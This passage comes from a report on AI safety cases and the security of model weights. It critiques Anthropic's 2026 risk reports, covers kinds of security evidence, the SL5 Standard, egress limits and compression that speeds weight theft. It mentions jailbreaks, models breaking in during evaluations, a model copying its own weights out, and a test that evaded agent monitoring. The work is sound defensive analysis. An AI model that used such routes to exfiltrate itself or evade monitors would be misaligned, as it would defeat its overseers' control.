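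Feakins and colleagues describe how established industries avoid this. A "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept each risk that remains after the safety measures or spend more to reduce it. The company also keeps a hazard log of the dangers it still has to deal with. The hypothetical developer could enter theft of the weights in such a log, with a named person and a list of unfinished work. The entry would be useful even if the safety case only assumes that the weights are secure.

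Assumptions also become outdated. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* mainly criticizes AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy a model, while established practice follows a system from early development until its retirement. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

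The criticism is somewhat too broad, since the paper concedes that some work on AI safety cases does discuss the earlier and later stages. But it is right about weight security. A thief can take the weights before the model goes on sale, and a stolen copy remains usable after the developer retires the model, so checking the assumption only on the day of release doesn't cover either period.

The most serious problem is that readers take an assumption as settled, so the condition easily disappears when someone summarises the safety case.

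Feakins and colleagues also object that the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues places evidence directly under the claim about novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting them. A sub-claim about weight security can easily have the same fault. A list of controls shows that the developer has done something about theft, but showing that those controls make theft by the attackers in question unlikely requires an argument.

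They also object to dividing a safety case into components, such as a separate case for pretraining, because the stages affect one another. The same worry applies to a separate security case. For example, better classifiers can make theft more attractive, and neither team would see this from its own document. So someone has to check regularly that the two cases are still consistent.

### When an assumption is enough

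The developer should argue that the weights are secure if plausible values of the theft probability would change the conclusion of the safety case. Otherwise, stating this as an assumption is enough.

To apply the rule, the developer compares its range for the theft probability with the largest value the safety case can tolerate. For an older model whose risk after theft is only 0.1 per cent a year, the safety case holds as long as the theft probability is below 11 per cent, given the tolerated risk and closed risk used earlier. The table compares this model with others. The ranges for the older model are invented.

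| Model | Plausible theft probability | Largest acceptable value | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model with a sound inability claim | Any | No limit | Explain why theft doesn't matter |
| Older model | 1–6% | 11% | Declare an assumption |
| Older model that a state may want | 1–15% | 11% | Argue for it |
| Current model | 11–47% | 2.9% | Change the conclusion |

In the last row, the developer believes the claim is false, so assuming it would be worse than useless and arguing for it wouldn't help. The developer has to reduce the risk or accept that the safety case fails.

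"Plausible" should mean plausible to an informed sceptic, because a developer that wants to release its model will find a narrow range easy to believe in. The rule also means that making the assumption takes some work, since the developer needs at least a rough range to know that an assumption is enough. A page of reasoning might do for the older model, where the range stays well below the limit.

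It is tempting to relax the rule and accept any assumption that is probably true. Suppose that the developer of the current model had better security and was 90 per cent sure that its theft probability was 1 per cent, but thought it might have overlooked a flaw that would make it 30 per cent. The average is

$$0.9\times 1\% + 0.1\times 30\% = 3.9\%$$

This is above the limit of 2.9 per cent, so the model fails even though the assumption is very likely true. Most of the risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that the assumption is wrong, and a developer that wrote only "we assume a theft probability of 1 per cent" would have left out that risk.

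A developer that decides to argue for weight security can do so in a sub-claim of the safety case or in a separate security case. A sub-claim is simpler if only one safety case needs the argument and the argument can be made public. A developer with several models, or with evidence it has to keep confidential, is better off with a security case. It must then claim no more in the safety case than the security case supports. For example, if the security case covers only the developer's own servers, the developer can't cite it as evidence that copies of the weights at the cloud partner are secure.

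### Theft in Anthropic's February 2026 report

Anthropic's February risk report is a good test because its argument explicitly includes theft. The relevant part covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who want to use a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic rated its models' contribution to this risk as "very low but not negligible".

For the models under its stronger ASL-3 protections, it considered eight ways in which such a person might get sustained help:

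| Variant | How the person gets help | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A publicly known universal jailbreak | Rare |
| 2 | A universal jailbreak they find themselves | Plausible, but few exist and most weaken the model |
| 3 | A universal jailbreak from someone else, such as a black-market seller | Unlikely |
| 4 | A trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers | Unlikely, though not implausible |
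| 5 | Stealing the weights and using them privately | Very challenging for most attackers |
| 6 | A version without safeguards that another thief has made fairly widely available | Unlikely |
| 7 | Redacted | Redacted |
| 8 | Harmless-looking questions that add up | Unlikely |

Anthropic explicitly states a conclusion about weight theft but doesn't develop it into a full sub-claim. It refers to an appendix for its security controls and to a list of attackers it doesn't claim to stop.

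Anthropic gives much more detailed evidence on jailbreaks than on weight theft. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and it reported that more than 100 outside hackers a month had been looking for them since May 2025. It estimated that highly effective, publicly known ones would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It gives no comparable figure for theft.

Variant 5 holds up fairly well because whoever steals the weights also wants the weapon and, by definition, has limited resources. Anthropic's security doesn't aim to stop states or the ten or so groups with state-level resources, but this variant isn't about them. The main gap is an employee with access to the weights who wants to build a weapon, though such employees are surely very few.

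The phrase "very challenging for most attackers" is hard to base a probability on. If 1,000 groups want to steal the weights and 990 of them can't, the phrase is accurate, but the risk depends entirely on the other ten.

The exclusions matter in Variant 6. The person who wants the weapon doesn't have to steal the weights themselves, so the thief can be anyone, including a state or a senior employee. Anthropic considers this variant unlikely because the weights are difficult to steal and the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down.

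Anthropic doesn't claim to stop the attackers most able to steal the weights, so the first reason is unsupported for them. The second reason relies on a leak being more like a jailbreak than it is. Anthropic expects someone building a weapon to need help for weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a day is of limited use. But if the weights are available for a day, anyone who downloads them keeps them.

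A thief could also sell the weights privately to a few buyers. Anthropic considers private sales of jailbreaks in variant 3, but variant 6 covers only a version that is "relatively widely available". Unless the redacted variant 7 covers private sales of weights, the argument does not address them.

The hypothetical developer's invented figures illustrate how large the gap might be. Multiplying each group's theft probability by its chance of spreading the model gives 1.2 per cent a year for staff, 1.5 per cent for OC4 and 0.6 per cent for OC5. The total is about 3.3 per cent, which is unlikely in ordinary language. Anthropic also stated that its rating would hold if every developer had similar models and practices. With five such companies, the chance that at least one model is stolen and spread is about 15 per cent a year.

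### Does the argument support "very low"?

The rating could still be right if a stolen model would do little harm. Anthropic has some evidence on this from a controlled trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, which is close to what a thief would have. They scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those who had only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained critical failures.

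But the February report was mainly about the more capable Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic didn't repeat the trial. Anthropic acknowledged significant uncertainty about how much these models would help in the real world, and wrote that without its safeguards, publicly known jailbreaks would be "a very significant threat model". If so, a published copy of the weights would also be a very significant threat model.

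So the argument doesn't establish the rating without another step, such as evidence that states and senior employees are unlikely to steal the weights, or that they would keep them secret if they did. Such evidence may well exist, since a state would have good reasons not to share a stolen model and Anthropic may know a lot about its own staff. Even then, a reader couldn't check the rating precisely because, as thezvi remarks, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition.

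METR, an outside evaluation organisation, reached a similar verdict on a different "very low" rating in the same report, for AI that automates research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only Anthropic's original evidence, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later. No argument of that kind has yet been published for theft.

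Anthropic also acknowledged that its case for the safeguards rests on several key assumptions, and listed seven things it monitors in case they stop holding. These include new jailbreaks, leaked credentials and differences between cloud platforms, but not theft of the weights. The company's security staff do watch for intruders, but nothing in the list would lead anyone to revise the rating if they found one. The report's section on security monitoring also refers readers to Appendix 7.12 for details of weight security, but the appendices end at 7.9 and the details are in 7.8. The slip is trivial, but links between safety and security documents break in this way when nobody is responsible for them.

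### The April and August reports

The April report on Mythos Preview has a section on weight security that repeats February's list of controls and attacker scope almost word for word, but the controls serve a different purpose there. Anthropic limits the report to harm that the model might do on its own initiative, excluding intentional misuse. Weight security matters in this case because it might stop the model from copying itself out.

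Anthropic wrote the reused text with human attackers in mind. It acknowledges that its blocking measures, which include weight security, are not directly targeted at the dangers the report covers, and that Mythos Preview occasionally gets relatively sensitive internal access. If that access ever includes systems that process the weights, the model counts as a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's definition, the kind of attacker the controls are not meant to stop. An author who cites a security argument in a new safety case has to check again which attackers it covers.

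By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk from very low to low, and had revised February's rating to match. Its attacker scope had not changed. It raised the ratings because of the unfiltered contractor traffic described earlier, which Anthropic had overlooked in its February report. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as writing that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

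Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" even though its review had found no clearly concerning misuse. This was right, because a gap in the argument should lower confidence whether or not anyone has exploited it. For the same reason, the rating should also reflect the attackers the argument leaves out, a gap that was known from the start. "Low" allows for a greater risk of theft than "very low" did, but the published reasons for the change were about contractors.

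The August report also has no separate threat model for cyberattacks, as the blogger who reviewed it points out. Anthropic therefore gives no rating for the harm hackers could do with a stolen model, although hacking is one of the most likely reasons to steal it. A statement about weight security can't make up for the missing rating, because the report makes no claim about cyber risk for it to support.

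### Wording for the safety case

The hypothetical developer might be tempted to write:

> We assume that our model weights remain secure. We protect them with industry-leading controls and consider theft very unlikely.

This version is bad for reasons beyond its vagueness. The first sentence is an assumption and the second is a claim, so a reader can't tell whether the developer needs to provide evidence. The developer doesn't say which copies of the weights or which attackers it means. "Very unlikely" might mean 1 per cent, at which the safety case passes, or 10 per cent, at which it fails. Nobody has to withdraw the statement if the controls get worse.

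A good version takes more space. The figures come from the developer's earlier estimates, and the job titles and documents are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that an attacker in scope obtains a usable copy of a listed asset during the period is between 2 and 11 per cent. |
| Assets | Every item marked "weight-security claim" in our asset table of 1 December 2026, including copies held by our cloud partner and on the government's classified network. |
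| Attackers in scope | Outsiders up to OC3, all our staff, and cloud staff with physical access to the machines but no approved access to the weights. |
| Attackers left out | State operations at OC4 and OC5, and cloud staff with approved access. Including the state operations raises the chance of theft to between 11 and 47 per cent. We have no estimate yet for the cloud staff. |
| Period | 5 December 2026 to 4 December 2027. |
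| Confidence | The ends of each range are the lowest and highest figures that any member of our expert panel would defend. |
| Evidence | Security case, version 3: analysis of attack paths, outside testers' report, and list of people who can copy the weights. Two outside reviewers have read the full version. |
| Owner | The head of security keeps the claim up to date. The chief executive decides whether to accept the remaining risk. |
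| Expiry | 4 December 2027, or earlier if we add a cloud provider, train a much more capable model, change a defence that several attack paths share, or learn of a theft from any leading developer. |
| Claims that fail if this fails | Our classifiers block almost every dangerous request. We close the accounts of people who keep trying. We can withdraw the model within a month. |
| Claims that don't depend on it | DNA suppliers screen their orders. |
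| Result | Our limit for total risk requires a chance of theft below 2.9 per cent from all attackers together. We do not meet it. |

The last row is the most uncomfortable, and a developer could easily omit it and still have a document that looks thorough. A reader would then have to combine this claim with the risk estimate to discover that the safety case fails.

The head of security and the chief executive have separate roles because the person who runs the defences shouldn't also decide whether they are good enough. The list of claims that fail should come from the theft test, so that nobody has to work it out during an emergency. The list should also state each claim in full, because numbers such as "C2.2.3" change when someone edits the safety case.

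For the older model, whose safety case tolerates a theft probability of up to 11 per cent, a declared assumption is enough:

> We assume, without arguing for it here, that the chance of anyone stealing this model's weights before 4 December 2027 is at most 6 per cent. Our conclusion still holds if the chance is as high as 11 per cent. The head of security agreed to the 6 per cent figure on 1 December 2026 and will tell the owner of this safety case if it rises.

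This assumption is safe to use because of the 11 per cent threshold. If the head of security later raises the estimate to 8 per cent, the conclusion still holds and the safety case doesn't need rewriting. If the estimate reaches 12 per cent, the developer can no longer rely on the assumption.

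## Gathering and checking evidence that the controls work

A developer that argues that its weights are secure, instead of assuming it, needs evidence that its controls would stop the attackers it has named. Developers mostly publish descriptions of their controls. These descriptions help a reviewer decide what to test, but a described control may be missing from some servers or may not work.

### Six kinds of evidence

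The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest, but a thorough audit can be stronger evidence than a careless attack exercise. The attacker classes are rough judgements.

| Evidence | What it can show | Attackers it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of controls | Which measures the developer says it uses | None by itself | Whether the measures are in place everywhere and work |
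| Certification | The company manages security in an orderly way | OC1, some of OC2 | Whether a determined thief could get the weights |
| Configuration audit | The settings matched the design on the day of the audit | OC1, OC2 and the easier OC3 routes | Flaws in the design; bribery and deception |
| Penetration test | What a few skilled testers can do in a few weeks | OC2, some OC3 outsiders | Slower attacks, and methods the contract rules out |
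| Sustained attack exercise | What a skilled team can do over months, including from an employee's account | OC3, a little of OC4 | Attack methods that only states have |
| Review by people with classified knowledge | Whether the defences would withstand methods that states use | OC4 and OC5 | Outsiders can't check the reasoning |

**Certification.** For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accounting firm examines whether the controls a company describes worked over a period, usually several months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that the company has a system for finding and managing its information-security risks. The company proposes which systems either audit will cover, so an audit could include the service that customers use but leave out the research servers. Neither audit requires the auditor to test the controls by attempting a theft.

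The wording of a company's claim also matters, because a company can align itself with a standard without involving an auditor. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied its first ASL-3 model, stated that the company held both, along with ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said only that the company had attempted to broadly align its security programme with these three standards.

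A configuration audit compares a system's actual settings with the intended ones. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during outside evaluations show why such audits are necessary, since a misconfigured test environment caused them. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. No weights were at risk, but a wrong setting on a server that holds weights could also go unnoticed.

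Auditors can repeat many of these checks with little effort. Suppose an auditor tries to write a dummy weights file to 300 randomly chosen storage locations outside the developer's perimeter, and the system blocks every attempt. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of such locations would accept the file. This test covers only one way of losing the weights.

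A penetration test by two people working for three weeks takes six person-weeks, compared with 260 for an OC3 group of ten working for six months and 5,200 for an OC4 operation of 100 working for a year. The testers can partly make up for this difference if the developer shows them its network plans, but they usually can't bribe anyone or break into an employee's home. A successful test proves that there is a way in, but testers may fail only because they ran out of time.

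**Sustained attack exercises** are more informative if some testers start inside the network, because otherwise testers can spend the whole exercise on a strong outer defence and leave the inner ones untested. In the earlier example of an attack path, a gang that had reached the weights had a 10 per cent chance of getting them out. To check that figure, the developer could start testers on a server with a dummy file and let them make ten separate attempts to get it out.

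If they succeed once, the result fits the estimate of 10 per cent. But with so few attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound is 39 per cent, which would raise the yearly chance of theft by this path from 2 per cent to about 8 per cent. The exercise is still useful because it shows how the successful attempt worked.

There is no settled definition of a top-tier exercise. *AI Security Priorities* ranks writing specifications for such an exercise as the second most cost-effective project in the field. Several of its authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such exercises. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the authors' interests had influenced the recommendations.

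Many attacks by states never become public, so ordinary testers may not know which methods to imitate. Someone with access to classified intelligence can tell the developer that a defence it trusts no longer works. This helps most when a team can then test the defence with tools comparable to the attackers'. A team that spends months attacking the real system gathers much more evidence than a former intelligence official who spends an afternoon reading the developer's plans.

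### Anthropic's ten controls

An appendix on weight security in Anthropic's February report lists ten "notable" controls. These are only a selection, because the company had added more than 100 controls for ASL-3 by May 2025.

| Control | How it hinders a thief | What a reviewer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Large files take longer to leave the network and are easier to notice | The limits, and which connections they cover |
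| Two-person approval | A second employee must approve access to the weights | Which people and programs can read them without asking |
| Software allowlists | Only approved programs run on staff devices | How a program gets approved |
| Hardware keys | Logging in takes a physical token that won't work on a fake login page | Which accounts can log in another way |
| Approved devices | Only company-managed devices can log in to systems with weights | How many devices qualify |
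| Storage restrictions | The cloud system refuses to write weights outside the security perimeter | Whether it recognises renamed or split files |
| Short sessions | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Whether automated accounts are exempt |
| Network separation | An intruder in a less sensitive network can't easily reach a more sensitive one | Every connection between the networks |
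| Central monitoring | Software searches the combined logs for unusual activity | How many test intrusions it caught |
| Location rules | Sensitive operations fail from unapproved networks, even with a valid login | What a thief could do from an approved network |

These controls can back one another up. If a thief sends an engineer to a fake login page, the hardware key won't work there. If malware steals the engineer's session after a genuine login, the thief can use it for at most an hour, and only from an approved network. The thief may then have to work through the engineer's laptop, where the allowlist blocks unapproved programs. Even then, the thief needs a second employee's approval to reach the weights and has to get a very large file past the egress limits.

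This is a sensible design, and its strength depends on details that Anthropic hasn't published.

**Coverage.** Two-person approval could cover every employee and still miss one of the best routes to the weights, which is the software that loads them onto servers. Under Anthropic's two-person rule, an employee who wants access to weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get someone else's approval. The permission then expires automatically. But servers also have to load the weights whenever they start, and the hypothetical developer can't ask two people every time one of its 625 running copies restarts. Some of its software must therefore be able to read the weights without approval, and a thief who takes over that software doesn't need approval either.

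Anthropic groups the attacks it considers into six categories: compromised staff devices, supply chain attacks, physical attacks, compromised cloud systems, attackers extending their access, and removal of data. None of the ten controls in its February list is aimed mainly at physical attacks, so a reviewer who relied only on that list would have no evidence about that category. In May 2025 the company described physical measures, including layered office security and secure destruction of storage media, and it presumably still has them.

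The allowlist also has a gap in the supply chain category. It stops unfamiliar programs, but it may not stop an approved program that an attacker tampered with before it reached the company. Anthropic says allowlisting, combined with other device-protection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware".

In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Every large company has such exceptions, and Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning them. But it didn't say how many there were, and exceptions don't appear in the February list, so a reviewer can't tell whether the company has eliminated them or left them off the list.

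Anthropic also called its egress limits preliminary in 2025, and expected them to eventually become strict enough that a thief would find it very difficult to remove weights before being noticed. In February it wrote that the limits make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", but almost any limit would do that.

Anthropic hires penetration testers and runs exercises that simulate attacks. It also reported in May 2025 that outside audits of its initial ASL-3 design had produced important suggestions for improvement. It didn't publish what the testers tried, how far they got or whether anyone checked the fixes, so the tests are mainly evidence that Anthropic looks for weaknesses.

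The redactions make the list even harder to judge. Besides the February redaction about two-person approval, Anthropic removed the entire appendix immediately before the one on weight security, including its title, citing public safety. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in August, so any one control is more likely than not to have a redacted caveat. Such a caveat could be very serious, for example that the egress limits don't yet apply at one data centre, or minor, for example that there is a short delay in updating the allowlist.

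### The SL5 Standard

RAND's security levels describe what a system should withstand, but an auditor needs specific requirements to check. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun writing such requirements for the highest level, SL5. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators.

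The draft is built on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many high-security organisations already use. It keeps the catalogue's wording and adds guidance for AI companies. It has 43 controls and enhancements in ten families:

| Family | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people must authorise sensitive operations on weights |
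| Configuration management | 1 | Only tested, signed software runs where the weights are |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Entrances have two sets of interlocking doors |
| Programme management | 1 | A team from several departments handles insider threats |
| Personnel security | 3 | Staff with the most access undergo new checks every 13 months |
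| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts require security features in AI chips |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Inspectors examine critical hardware, for example with X-rays |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| System and information integrity | 5 | AI chips reject unsigned firmware |

In the proposed design, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave stays within one building. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside it, because all code needs testing and a cryptographic signature before it runs. A hardware limit on outgoing data is the last defence.

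Thiergart and colleagues begin with buildings, chips and staff because companies have to plan these years ahead. A company can change a password rule in a day, but a chipmaker has to add a security feature before it finishes the design, and adding radio shielding to a finished data centre is difficult. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because the main intended user is a company close to fully automating AI research, and Anthropic's roadmap allows for that as soon as early 2027.

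A developer can't yet use the draft to show that it has reached SL5, because many necessary controls are still missing and some important values are blank, including the speed limit for outgoing data. The draft also has no measures specifically against a misaligned model, though many of its defences against states would help. Thiergart and colleagues think private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help.

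The draft allows a company's own chief security officer or site manager to certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A self-certified building might well be secure, but an outside reader would have little more than the company's word for it, even though the standard is meant to protect against the strongest attackers.

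A network without outside connections also can't serve the public, so even a perfect SL5 network would protect only the copies of a model that a company uses internally. The hypothetical developer would still need separate evidence for the copies that serve its customers.

### Hardware that holds the weights

Better hardware could protect copies of the weights that the developer has to keep in less secure places. *AI Security Priorities*, whose rankings drew on more than 20 experts and leaders, places confidential computing fourth among the most important projects and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module would be a specialised, tamper-resistant device that protects weights from theft or misuse. The agenda treats it as something the field still has to design and build, so a developer can't use it as evidence today.

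Confidential computing is further along. The SL5 Standard calls for a version in which encrypted weights enter the AI chip, which decrypts them internally and encrypts anything sensitive before sending it out. Even an attacker who has taken over the surrounding computer can't use it to read the chip's protected memory. The chip also detects physical tampering and might respond by erasing sensitive data.

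Current products don't do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor may also defeat the chip's protection. Commercial chip makers don't claim to stop physical attacks. No existing mechanism stops an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak the weights. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the main processor and checks that tasks run in an approved order, but this demonstration isn't evidence about the chips in a developer's data centre.

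This matters for the hypothetical developer because its security claim covers cloud staff who can physically reach the machines. Evidence that its chips support confidential computing would help show that someone who had taken over the server's software couldn't steal the weights. It wouldn't show the same for a technician with the right equipment, because the chipmaker's guarantee excludes that attack.

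### How much to publish

A developer has good reasons to keep some evidence secret. A thief who knew the threshold for an alarm could stay just below it, and an AI model that learned about weaknesses in the developer's monitoring might use them. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version partly to keep them out of training data.

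Secrecy about the controls can hide weak security, and it is a poor defence by itself. Cryptographers have long designed systems to remain secure when an attacker knows everything except the key. Employees know much of how a company's defences work, and a capable state may find out. If the controls would fail once an attacker learned how they work, the developer should tell its reviewers.

Most of what outsiders need isn't a blueprint. The developer could publish this without much danger:

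> Two-person approval covers 97 per cent of the accounts that can read the weights. The oldest of the 14 exceptions is five months old. An outside team tested the rule in October, found two ways around it and confirmed in November that we had closed both.

A reviewer would learn far more from these invented figures than from the statement "we require two-person approval". The names of the 14 accounts belong in a private document, because they would help a thief much more than the number does.

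Someone outside the company still has to check that the published figures are true. One option is to show everything to a trusted reviewer. Anthropic (2025) did this for its pilot report on sabotage by its models, with METR as the outside reviewer. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information from any of the four participating companies was important to its conclusions. A similar statement about Anthropic's six hidden caveats would largely settle whether they matter.

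External review depends on choosing the right reviewer. An expert in AI behaviour may not notice a badly designed computer network, and a reviewer who needs the company's permission for the next review may hesitate to criticise it. Reviewers can still disagree with the company publicly, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows.

Another option is a public summary with a private annex. The summary gives the claim, the scope and figures like those above, and the annex holds the network plans and full test results. This works only if someone reads both and confirms that the summary omits nothing that would change the conclusion. Otherwise the annex adds little for the public, who can't know what is in it.

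Government testers can use classified knowledge and, if the law allows, demand access that a company would refuse a private reviewer. They are the best choice for claims about OC4 and OC5. But they may be unable to explain their verdict, and an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may want to keep it for its own use. People in other countries may also doubt a government's verdict on one of its own leading companies.

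For most developers, the best arrangement is probably to have an independent security team check a summary and annex, and to add government testers when the claim covers state attackers. Publication isn't enough by itself, and Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy proposals that transparency alone isn't sufficient for advanced AI.

### Outside reviews in 2025 and 2026

No leading developer appears to have published the full results of an outside attempt to steal its weights. The audits Anthropic mentioned in May 2025 come closest in subject, but the public knows only that they examined the initial design and recommended improvements. A good audit should find problems at that stage, but finding them doesn't show whether the finished controls worked.

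METR has published several reviews on related questions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of dangerous actions on their own initiative. METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. That report includes an appendix on weight security, but METR was assessing sabotage by the model. Even if METR had agreed completely with Anthropic, its review wouldn't have shown that the weights were safe from theft by a crime syndicate or an employee.

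METR's report has a similar limit. This pilot assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside human control. Such an agent might try to copy weights, but a human thief could use many routes that an agent can't, such as bribing a technician.

The most practical test took place in early 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. This is good evidence about the monitoring. A determined outsider found problems that the company's staff had missed, which is a reason to test the controls on weights in a similar way.

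Anthropic has made only a loose commitment to more review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promises to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an external review, but thezvi notes that it didn't request one for the August report.

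### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer of a security case should be able to get an answer to each of these questions, in private if necessary:

1. Which files and locations did the evidence cover, and do they match the asset table?
2. Which attacker did the testers imitate, with how many people, how much time and what starting access?
3. What share of the relevant accounts, devices and sites does each control cover?
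4. How many exceptions are there, how old are they, and who approved them?
5. How far did the testers get, and has anyone retested the repairs?
6. Which control do most attack paths share, and who has tested that one?
7. Who chose and paid the testers, and could they publish a disagreement?
8. Has somebody independent read the redacted parts and said whether they change the conclusion?
9. When did the work take place, and what has changed since?

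When a question about a control goes unanswered, the developer should widen its range for the theft probability. This doesn't mean the control is bad, but a reviewer who doesn't know whether it covers half the servers can't rule out that it leaves them out.

Suppose the hypothetical developer supports its claim for the year starting 5 December 2026 with an ISO 27001 certificate, a penetration test from February and an inspection of its own data centre. Together they support much less than the developer claims, even though all three are genuine and the results were good.

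In the penetration test, two outsiders spent three weeks trying to get into the network and failed. That is evidence only about outside attackers, but the claim also covers the developer's staff, who are already inside the network and have valid logins. The developer needs a test that starts from an ordinary employee's account, and another that starts from the account of someone who can approve access to the weights.

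The inspection covered the wrong copies, or at least too few of them. It was limited to the servers that run the released model, but the version that refuses almost nothing is on the research servers, and the cloud partner holds more copies. A contract with the partner wouldn't show that its copies are secure. Anthropic, for instance, sensibly requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people and their own penetration tests, but a reviewer still needs evidence that each partner meets this requirement.

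The test is also out of date. The developer connected the cloud partner in September, seven months after the test, which created routes to the weights that the test didn't cover. Even a recent publication can contain old evidence. Anthropic's August report, for example, covers events only up to 15 July, almost five months before the start of the hypothetical claim. The developer could repeat the test or limit its claim to the systems that haven't changed, but it shouldn't present the old result as current.

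## Calculating how fast weights could leave through the network

Most evidence about security controls comes from tests, but an egress limit also gives the developer something it can calculate. Weights are very large files, so a cap on how fast data can leave the network sets a minimum time for copying them out:

$$\text{minimum time} = \frac{\text{size of the file}}{\text{maximum rate}}$$

At 1 MB per second, the hypothetical developer's 2 TB of weights would take two million seconds, or about 23 days, to transfer out. Even a very skilled thief couldn't transfer them faster without bypassing the rate limit.

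Greenblatt (2024) argued for upload limits in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are far larger than most secrets that hackers steal, such as emails or source code, and upload limits are relatively simple to enforce. Greenblatt gave a 25 per cent chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

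The bound gets weaker if the thief can shrink the file, or if the developer has to raise the limit to serve its customers.

### How compression shortens the time

Developers often compress weights up to fourfold to make a model cheaper to run, and this compression has to keep the model fast. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief's compression doesn't have to, because the thief can spend time and computing power restoring the model afterwards.

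They compressed two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family, then restored and briefly retrained them to repair the damage. The table compares their method with AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that still have to run fast. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | Score, new method | Score, AQLM |
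|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

Brown and colleagues conclude that 16-fold compression reduces quality only slightly. That conclusion depends on results from the smaller model, for which the closest measurement was at about 14-fold compression. The larger model lost 22 points at only 11-fold compression, possibly because it was retrained on 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) instead of 1 billion.

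Larger models may be easier to compress. The weights of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters stayed close to the originals even after 160-fold compression, but the researchers did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. All of their models had far fewer than a trillion parameters.

The developer should still assume at least 16-fold compression, because the bound has to hold against a thief who is better at this than the researchers were. The 2 TB then becomes 125 GB, and the minimum time at 1 MB per second falls from 23 days to about 35 hours. At 160-fold it would be three and a half hours. (These reductions start from two bytes per parameter, so they don't multiply with the fourfold compression that developers already use.)

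The paper also tests three defences that alter the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. If the compressed file grew by the same share, the theft would take one to three and a half hours longer.

Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could convert the pieces back to a common form. They recovered a single layer with little effort, but relearning the whole model at once was much harder, so overcoming the defence might still take a thief some extra effort.

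They were most positive about a forensic watermark, a hidden message in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. After fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, they could still read the whole message without errors. They did not test deliberate removal, and heavy compression would probably disturb the weights more than light fine-tuning does. The watermark can only help the developer trace a copy that has already turned up, so it does not slow a theft.

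### Why inference servers are the hard case

A server that stores backups rarely needs to send much data out, so a low limit causes little trouble. An inference server, which runs the model for customers, has to send them text all day, so its limit can't be lower than that traffic.

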